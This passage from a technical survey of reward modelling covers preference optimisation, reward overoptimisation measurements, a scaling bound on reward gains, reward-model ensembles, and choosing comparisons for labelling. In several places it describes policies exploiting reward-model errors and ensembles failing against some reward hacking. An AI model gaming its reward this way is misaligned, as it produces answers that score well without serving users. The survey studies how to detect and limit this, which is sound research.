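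They also propose a compromise, hybrid preference optimisation, which keeps the loss of direct preference optimisation on the existing comparisons and adds a KL penalty calculated from newly sampled responses, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B, ordinary direct preference optimisation lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method kept it at 8.09. However, the hybrid method's win rate on summaries was still below published results for proximal policy optimisation.

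Responses outside the data can be better than those in it. Direct preference optimisation often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the probability of other responses must rise. Song and colleagues show that these can be better responses that never appeared in the data, provided shared weights carry the preference over correctly and the data cover the relevant features. Without shared weights, the probability may go to worse responses.

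The later paper *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also supports using new responses. It reports that direct preference optimisation performs better and improves more steadily when the compared responses come from the current policy. This approach requires new comparisons during training, whereas the hybrid method needs only new responses.

### Gold reward rises and then falls

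Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human judgements with the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

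Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method and reward model. For best-of-N, the gain is at first proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and disappears entirely at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. If the peak came at N = 100, the whole gain would be gone at N of about 5 million.

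Gao and colleagues found the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. The researchers attribute the fall after the peak mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, as in the length example, rather than to random error in the scores.

More comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but the constants did not vary as regularly with the amount of data as they did with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

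In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold reward, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

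The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

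Gao and colleagues point out that a gold reward model can't show the further losses that occur when the labels differ from what people want. If raters reward answers that merely look correct, the gold reward could keep rising while the answers become less useful.

### How much reward can a number of comparisons support?

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed the missing law for data size in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the largest possible gain grows roughly like $\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows.

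Their model treats optimisation as picking from a large pool of responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random selection of these responses relevant, and any given response is relevant with probability $p$. The $M$ compared pairs are fixed without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts that will come later. The policy sees the labels and picks a relevant response. Its gain $G$ is the average gold reward of its picks minus that of the starting policy, which knows nothing about the rewards. For every such policy,

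$$G \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof is short and consists of one argument for $K$ and one for $M$. For $K$, it uses a standard inequality which limits how much any average can change when one distribution moves a given KL divergence from another. Under the starting policy, the reward follows a bell curve. The inequality then gives, for any positive number $t$,

$$G \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

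The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This also explains the square root that Gao and colleagues measured.

For $M$, notice that $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses, of which at most $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt on average. The labels provide no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of $Z$, the largest advantage among the relevant compared responses, or zero if none is better than average. The largest of several numbers is no more than their sum when all are positive, so

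$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$G \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The argument never uses the form of the labels, so the same bound holds with and without Bradley-Terry noise. It would hold even if the policy knew the exact reward of every compared response.

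The table gives the bound for $p = 0.001$. Its last two columns show the KL divergence at which the limit from the data starts to apply, and the approximate N at which best-of-N reaches that divergence.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations | KL divergence where the data become the limit | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.26 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 6,000 | 2.26 | 2.6 | 34 |
| 60,000 | 3.10 | 4.8 | 330 |
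| 300,000 | 3.58 | 6.4 | 1,600 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.17 | 8.7 | 16,000 |

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the bound from 1.26 to 3.58 standard deviations. Another tenfold increase adds only 0.59. The bound grows slowly because the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with the number of draws. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

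They also prove that a policy can come close to the bound. In their construction, people compare every pair of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once, and the responses are ranked by their share of wins. For very large $M$ and $K$, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the bound. But the proof requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which takes 8 million comparisons when $p = 0.001$. It doesn't cover the sizes in the table, so the figures there are only upper limits.

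This model treats rewards as independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses that nobody compared. Real reward models depend on generalising to such responses, which this model represents only through the single number $p$. Nobody has measured $p$, and if it were 0.01, the gains for 600 and 300,000 comparisons would be 2.26 and 4.17. The model also assumes that rewards follow a bell curve. If their upper tail were longer, the best responses could be much better than the formula predicts.

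The model also doesn't explain why gold reward falls. The construction scores each response by its average reward given the labels, and in this model these scores are never too high on average, even among the responses that a policy selects. More optimisation would then stop raising gold reward, but would not lower it. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured comes from reward models whose scores can be too high on average among the selected responses.

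### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold standard. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split each set into 300 pairs with no response in common, for a total of 300,000 pairs. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, increasing the number of prompts while keeping 300 pairs per prompt.

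To measure the gain, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached for any N. They also reweighted the responses according to the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each series they fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation that the curve explains.

| Reward model | Labels | $R^2$, best-of-N | $R^2$, reweighting |
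|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Higher gold reward always preferred | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Drawn from the Bradley-Terry model | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Higher gold reward always preferred | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Drawn from the Bradley-Terry model | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Higher gold reward always preferred | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Bradley-Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, gave the same trend with a looser fit. The data rule out much faster growth. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, a curve proportional to $\sqrt M$ had an $R^2$ of 0.803, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in $M$.

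The fits don't establish the square root of the logarithm as firmly. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fits almost as well without noise (0.990) and slightly better with it (0.954), and the statistical tests don't distinguish between them. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range because $\log M$ only doubles from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The tests do favour the square root for the two larger reward models without noise. Since $a$ and $b$ are free, the fits support the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain that the theory predicts.

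A developer would also find it hard to reach these gains, because the researchers chose the best N using the gold reward, which isn't available in practice. They left reinforcement learning and human labels to future work. The law is therefore good evidence that returns diminish steeply when one reward model learns from another, but it is only a hypothesis about human preferences.

### Reward ensembles as a partial remedy

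A developer can look for overrated responses by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

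Suppose all five models give response A a score of 2, while four give response B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 8. B has the higher mean, 2.4 against 2, so averaging doesn't prevent the policy from exploiting the fifth model's error. Taking the lowest score gives 2 for A and 1 for B, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 2 for A and about −1.5 for B, so both of these conservative rules choose A.

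A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward, and the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward of best-of-N by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. Neither conservative rule led to any overoptimisation in best-of-N, but averaging the ensemble's rewards did when labels were flipped.

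Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With flipped labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The ensembles also helped with larger reward models or more comparisons, so they provided a benefit that scaling alone did not in the range tested.

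Disagreement among an ensemble's members reveals only the errors they don't share, so it can be small where all of them are badly wrong. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors either. If the members' errors have the same variance and any two have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five members reduces the typical error by 8%, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it by 11%. If the errors were independent, averaging five would reduce it by 55%.

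Eisenstein and colleagues found that this happens with real reward models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those Coste and colleagues studied, and both generalised better than a single reward model. But even separate pretraining didn't prevent some forms of reward hacking, because all the members made similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. They thought this was partly because all the members started from the same language model.

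Pessimism over an ensemble can also work without separate reward models. Barla and colleagues take the lowest of the scores implied by several policies trained with direct preference optimisation. They first subtract from each policy's scores its average score over responses it did not train on. This removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which would otherwise affect which score is lowest.

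A single model can estimate its own uncertainty too. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the score with a probability distribution over rewards and derives one effective reward from it, for example by assuming a pessimistic distribution close to the estimated one. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, this gives $m - v/(2\tau)$, where a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. This has the same form as subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's variance.

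*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty and lists several alternatives. One is the Laplace approximation, which estimates how far the weights, often only those in the final layer, could move without fitting the data much worse. This can reveal gaps in coverage that an ensemble misses. In Zhu and colleagues' example, five reward models trained on the same labels would all learn from the one misleading comparison and agree that A is best. A Laplace approximation with a broad prior would show that the data hardly constrain the first weight. However, it would not reveal a preference for length that all the raters share, because the labels would strongly support the weight on length.

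## Which comparisons are worth collecting?

Liu and colleagues estimate that each annotated pair cost them $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes, so $10,000 would pay for between 14,000 and 100,000 pairs. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide which pairs to show raters, how many raters should see each pair, and where the responses should come from. The largest reported saving comes from a method that collects new responses as the policy improves, uses uncertainty to select comparisons, and changes how the policy is trained. Careful selection alone can also help, but results are mixed.

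### Choosing pairs by expected information

A label reveals more about a reward function when its outcome is hard to predict and when the two responses have very different features. These two aims often conflict. Suppose the reward is one feature multiplied by an unknown weight $w$, and the responses differ by $z$ in that feature. The score gap is $wz$, and one label carries information $z^2p(1-p)$ about the weight. If the true weight is 1:

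| Difference in the feature | Share who prefer the better response | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The most informative pair is one on which 92% of people agree. When people are more evenly split, the label is less predictable, but the two responses hardly differ in the feature.

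When reward depends on several features, two very different responses can have similar rewards, such as a rude, accurate answer and a polite, inaccurate one. Suppose accuracy and politeness each have a weight of 1. In one pair, the first response is ahead by 2 in accuracy and behind by 2 in politeness, so the reward gap is zero. In another, the first response is ahead by 1 in both, so the gap is 2. Given 100 labels to collect, a rule that always picks the pair with the least predictable label would use them all on the first pair. Those labels can be used to estimate the difference between the two weights, but not their sum.

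D-optimal design avoids this by maximising the determinant of the information matrix. This matrix is the sum of $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ over all labels, where $z$ is now a vector. A larger determinant means that the plausible weights occupy a smaller volume. In the example, the determinant is zero if either pair gets all the labels and largest when each gets 50. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same criterion to choose both the rater and the pair, and notes that designs without the factor $p(1-p)$ may not be optimal.

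Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimal design to the final layer of a neural reward model, using the current model's predictions for $p$. They compared eight selection rules, including two versions of D-optimal design, on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts with responses from three language models and labels from gold reward models. In each round, they used a rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from a large random pool, then retrained the reward model. The two D-optimal versions ranked responses more accurately than the other rules, found better responses in best-of-500 selection and varied less between runs. They also did better with smaller batches, presumably because the predictions used to choose pairs were more up to date.

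Shen and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't give the number of labels saved. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) say that earlier work on active exploration achieved gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts than they used.

All the rules Shen and colleagues tested improved when a pair could contain responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues had already given a reason: such responses usually differ more in reward, so raters label them correctly more often. These comparisons would also determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards, which comparisons within a prompt leave open. However, a gold reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts has arbitrary constants too, so its labels across prompts may mean little. People might also struggle to say whether a good poem is better than a good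 medical answer.

### When selection goes wrong

Most of these rules rely on a reward model that is still learning. Suppose it gives two responses rewards that differ by 5 when people are evenly split between them. The factor $p(1-p)$ should be 0.25, but the model's estimate is 0.0066, about 38 times too low. A rule based on that estimate will tend to skip the pair that would expose the mistake. Early in training, the final-layer features are unreliable too, and Shen and colleagues say their method needs well-trained embeddings. Starting with random pairs, or with a design that ignores the model's predictions, reduces this risk.

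D-optimal design can also use labels on pairs whose order is already clear. Suppose one pair has an estimated reward gap of 3, give or take 2, and another has a gap of 0.3, give or take 0.8. In the first pair, the response with the higher estimate is almost certainly better, while in the second, either response could be better. A rule that targets the widest interval would still choose the first pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, subtract the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and choose the pair with the largest result. Here the results are −1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so they would choose the second.

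They prove that the saving can be large in an idealised case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a rule that targets the widest interval needs labels in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, while their rule needs labels in proportion to $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants.

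The advantage was smaller on real data. Zhao and Jun fitted a linear reward to HH-RLHF using fixed embeddings. D-optimal design improved accuracy quickly and then stalled, while choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps started slowly and caught up. The combined rule had the best accuracy overall. It also did best in best-of-8 selection, but some confidence intervals included zero. The rule aims to rank every pair correctly, which may not suit a developer who wants better responses, because it directs labels to near-ties, which take the most labels to settle and where choosing the wrong response matters least.

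Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from active selection. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, drawing new pairs from the current policy throughout training. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection helped most with Gemma 2B on harmlessness. Random selection lowered that model's accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, because some runs collapsed, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

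But Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) had found that small predicted gaps worked better, and D-optimal design gives little weight to pairs whose labels are nearly certain. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against choosing pairs by how informative they are. It also shows why developers should test any selection method against random pairs. The case for selection is probably strongest when labels are scarce. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) recommends its information-based pairing method for tight budgets and a different method when labels are almost unlimited.

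### Another label or another pair?

A second label on an old pair often costs about as much as a first label on a new one. Suppose a developer can afford 120 labels and wants to know how much people value an apology. Each prompt has one response with an apology and one without. On average, 70% of people prefer the response with the apology, but this share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

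A single label on a random prompt has a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Differences between prompts account for 0.04 of this, and chance in the individual label accounts for the other 0.17. With $m$ pairs and $k$ labels on each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{0.04}{m} + \frac{0.17}{mk}.$$

The second term depends only on the total number of labels, while the first grows as the number of pairs falls.

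| Use of 120 labels | Standard error of the average preference |
|---|---|
| 120 pairs, one label each | 0.042 |
| 40 pairs, three labels each | 0.049 |
| 24 pairs, five labels each | 0.056 |

New pairs are better than repeat labels for learning a general rule, even when some labels are randomly flipped, because flips average out across different pairs as well as they do on the same pair. Combining repeat labels by majority vote doesn't remove this advantage. If everyone prefers the apology and 20% of labels are flipped, the observed share preferring it is about 6.6 standard errors above an even split with 120 single labels, but only 5.0 above with 40 majority votes of three labels each.

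Repeated labels are better when the developer needs the correct label for a particular pair, as in a test set, because a majority vote reduces the effect of random flips. The MultiPref dataset has four labels for each pair, two from experts and two from other annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on one of the four, chosen at random to imitate ordinary data collection, but tests against the majority. About 26% of the labels were ties, which the researchers excluded, so a rule that selects close pairs could lose many labels to ties.

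Repeated labels also make sense when new pairs are expensive. If preparing a pair costs as much as $c$ labels, the best number of labels per pair under the variance formula is $\sqrt{0.17c/0.04}$, which is about two when $c = 1$ and about five when $c = 5$.

If the noise comes from raters having different standards, the developer should spread the labels over many people, whether or not the pairs are new. If all raters share a bias, collecting more labels or pairs will not remove it. The calculation also assumes that the reward model averages over pairs. A large network can instead fit individual wrong labels, and collecting several labels per pair could then reduce the resulting error.

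Measuring the preference for one pair precisely takes many labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that it takes 81 to 97 labels to estimate a preference probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Lin and colleagues therefore propose keeping the pairs with large predicted gaps, arguing that the loss from one label is then closer to the expected loss over many labels. This argument fails for individual pairs. If the model's gap $\Delta$ is correct, the average squared difference between the two losses is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, which is zero for an evenly split pair and largest at a gap of 2.4, where a label was also most informative in the one-feature example. In their experiments, keeping 60% of the pairs did raise Llama 2 7B's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from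 80% to 90%. But people had already labelled the discarded pairs, so the method saved no labels. Lin and colleagues also chose the 60% share after seeing the results.

### Building pairs from the best of N

Developers often generate N responses to a prompt, have a rater or reward model pick the best, and pair it with a worse one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns from such pairs, assuming the pick is always correct.

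Their clearest results are for rejected responses that are independent of the chosen one. The rejected response is either a separate random draw or the worst of a separate set of N draws. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it is strictly worse. If there are no ties, $y$ is the best of N with probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$. By the researchers' earlier theorem, the score is the logarithm of the chosen probability divided by the rejected probability, which gives

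$$r_{\text{random}}(y) = \log\frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{P(y)}, \qquad r_{\text{worst}}(y) = \log\frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{(1-F^-(y))^N - (1-F(y))^N},$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of drawing $y$. Both rewards keep the true order of the responses. The table applies the formulas to three equally common responses, A, B and C, where A is best and C is worst.

| Rejected response | N | Gap, A minus B | Gap, B minus C | Share of comparisons between B and C |
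|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random draw | 2 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Separate random draw | 4 | 1.47 | 2.71 | 10% |
| Separate random draw | 8 | 3.21 | 5.54 | 2% |
| Worst of N separate draws | 2 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 29% |
| Worst of N separate draws | 4 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 16% |
| Worst of N separate draws | 8 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 4% |

People's preferences are the same in every row, so the size of a gap does not measure how strongly they prefer one response to another. Raising N from 4 to 8 roughly doubles the gaps, so a policy trained with the same KL penalty would move much further from the reference policy.

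In practice, developers usually take both responses from the same N draws. The chosen response is then always truly better than the rejected one, so no label contradicts the true order, and the gaps between learned scores can grow without limit unless the scores are bounded. For bounded rewards, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned gaps approach those of the independent versions as N grows. The average squared difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is random, and exponentially when it is the worst. This result therefore guarantees the true order only approximately, and the guarantee is weak for small N.

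A larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because comparisons between middling and poor responses become rare. In a synthetic test with independent random rejections, large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2 but required twice as many generated responses. In this test, small N matched the accuracy of large N as the data grew but never exceeded it.

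Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce, but whether this helps depends on how much work it takes to find the best of the N responses. They write that a knockout tournament needs at most $\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds, and finding a winner takes $N-1$ comparisons. At N = 16, the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed at N = 2. A large N saves effort only if raters can pick the best of 16 responses about as quickly as the better of two, which may be true for images but is unlikely for long answers.

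The margin between two responses also depends on the model that writes them, and it grows faster with N if the model often produces responses of intermediate quality. In safety data, making lower-scoring responses more common improved accuracy, while making high-scoring responses more common lowered it substantially. More high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, probably because the model already produced many correct answers and few plausible mistakes.

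### Refreshing the data from the current policy

All of these choices become less useful if the policy starts producing responses unlike those in the data. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives this limited coverage as the reason to keep collecting comparisons during training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) sets out the usual procedure, in which the developer fits the reward model to the comparisons, optimises the policy against it, then draws new pairs from the updated policy for raters to label. If the policy has learned to produce responses that the reward model overrates, the new pairs will include them and raters can correct the error.

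Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several versions of this procedure, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 prompts. The offline version collected every pair from the starting model. The periodic version drew pairs from a new policy after every 25,600 labels, and the online version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. A fourth version was also online, but used an ensemble to estimate the reward's uncertainty and help choose responses.

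With fewer than 20,000 labels, the fourth version matched the result of offline training with 200,000. This tenfold reduction can't be credited to fresh responses alone, because the fourth version also used uncertainty-guided selection and a modified policy update. The modified update added a small positive constant to each training signal, without which online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million labels would match offline training with a billion, a thousandfold reduction, but this is an extrapolation.

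A larger reward model generated the simulated labels through the Bradley-Terry formula and also judged the results. The labels therefore followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and reflected the same standards as the final test. The savings in labels could be much smaller with real raters.

Refreshing the data also adds work. The periodic version retrains the reward model and policy from their starting points each time, using all the comparisons so far. Over eight periods, a single pass through the data each time would process 4.5 times as many comparisons as training once at the end. Online updates avoid this repetition, but raters have to keep working while training continues. Liu and colleagues collected 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At that pace, 20,000 labels would take seven to ten weeks, and 200,000 would take more than a year. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* suggests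 collecting more of the comparisons in early rounds, though its evidence also comes from simulated raters.

New samples may still miss the best responses. If the policy produces an excellent response once in 10,000 draws, 16 draws will include it only 0.16% of the time. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* therefore favours methods that encourage the policy to try responses whose rewards are uncertain.

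Comparing fresh responses can't make up for a poor labeller. In Oh and colleagues' harmlessness experiments, a weak reward model labelled new pairs throughout training. When scored by the same model, the trained policies often beat the starting model more than 90% of the time, but some lost over 10 points of accuracy on general benchmarks.
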